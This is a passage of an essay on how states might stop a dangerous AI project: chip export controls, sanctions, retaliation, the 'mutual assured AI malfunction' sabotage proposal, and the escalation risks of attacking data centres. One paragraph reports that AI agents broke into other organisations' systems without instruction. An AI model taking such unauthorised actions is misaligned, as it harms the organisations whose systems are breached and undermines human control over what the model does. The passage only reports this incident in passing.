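American chip controls show the effects and limits of such pressure. In November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The most advanced chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. AsiaOne quotes Bessent saying that China has ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own, though he thinks China is probably many years behind. Controls therefore delay the target, but they also give it a reason to make its own chips. They can also be evaded. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, helped to get restricted chips to China.

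These controls also have a different purpose from a treaty's trade measures. A sanction gives a state a reason to change its conduct only if the change would end the sanction. China could not get the chips by adopting a safe design, because Washington wants to stay ahead whatever China builds.

Sanctions invite retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of the month. Each country can hurt the other's industries, so each round of sanctions also does some harm to the country imposing it.

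If economic pressure fails, a government could try sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states should deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to disable such projects, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with attacks on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. In the deterrence condition, sabotage raises the chance that the project fails instead of adding a fine afterwards, so the threat could deter even a state that expects to gain decisive power. But the saboteur has to know where the project is and distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary research.

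Past sabotage has mostly just delayed its targets. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret and more determined nuclear weapons programme. A state that lost a visible data centre might likewise build the next one underground. A year's delay is still valuable if others use it to prepare defences or negotiate, as Lifland hopes to do with a pause.

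An attack on a nuclear-armed state could also cause a greater disaster than the one it was meant to prevent. Suppose a project has a 5 per cent chance of ending in a global catastrophe, and bombing it would halve that risk but create a 3 per cent chance of nuclear war. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the attack makes the world slightly more dangerous. These numbers are invented, but a government deciding whether to attack would have to guess the real ones in a hurry, using intelligence that might be wrong.

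It might also respond to an attack that nobody ordered. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems without being instructed to. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a similar intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not deliberate. That assurance would be even harder to believe if both governments had adopted a policy of sabotage. The incident channel could help with this, though it does not make anyone adopt a safe design.

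All these responses require the refusing state to be weaker than the states trying to stop it, or at least dependent on them. The United States is home to most of the leading developers and has great influence over the countries that make the chips. If its government decided to build an unconstrained system, or protected a company that did, other countries could close their markets, but they would have little chance of stopping the project.
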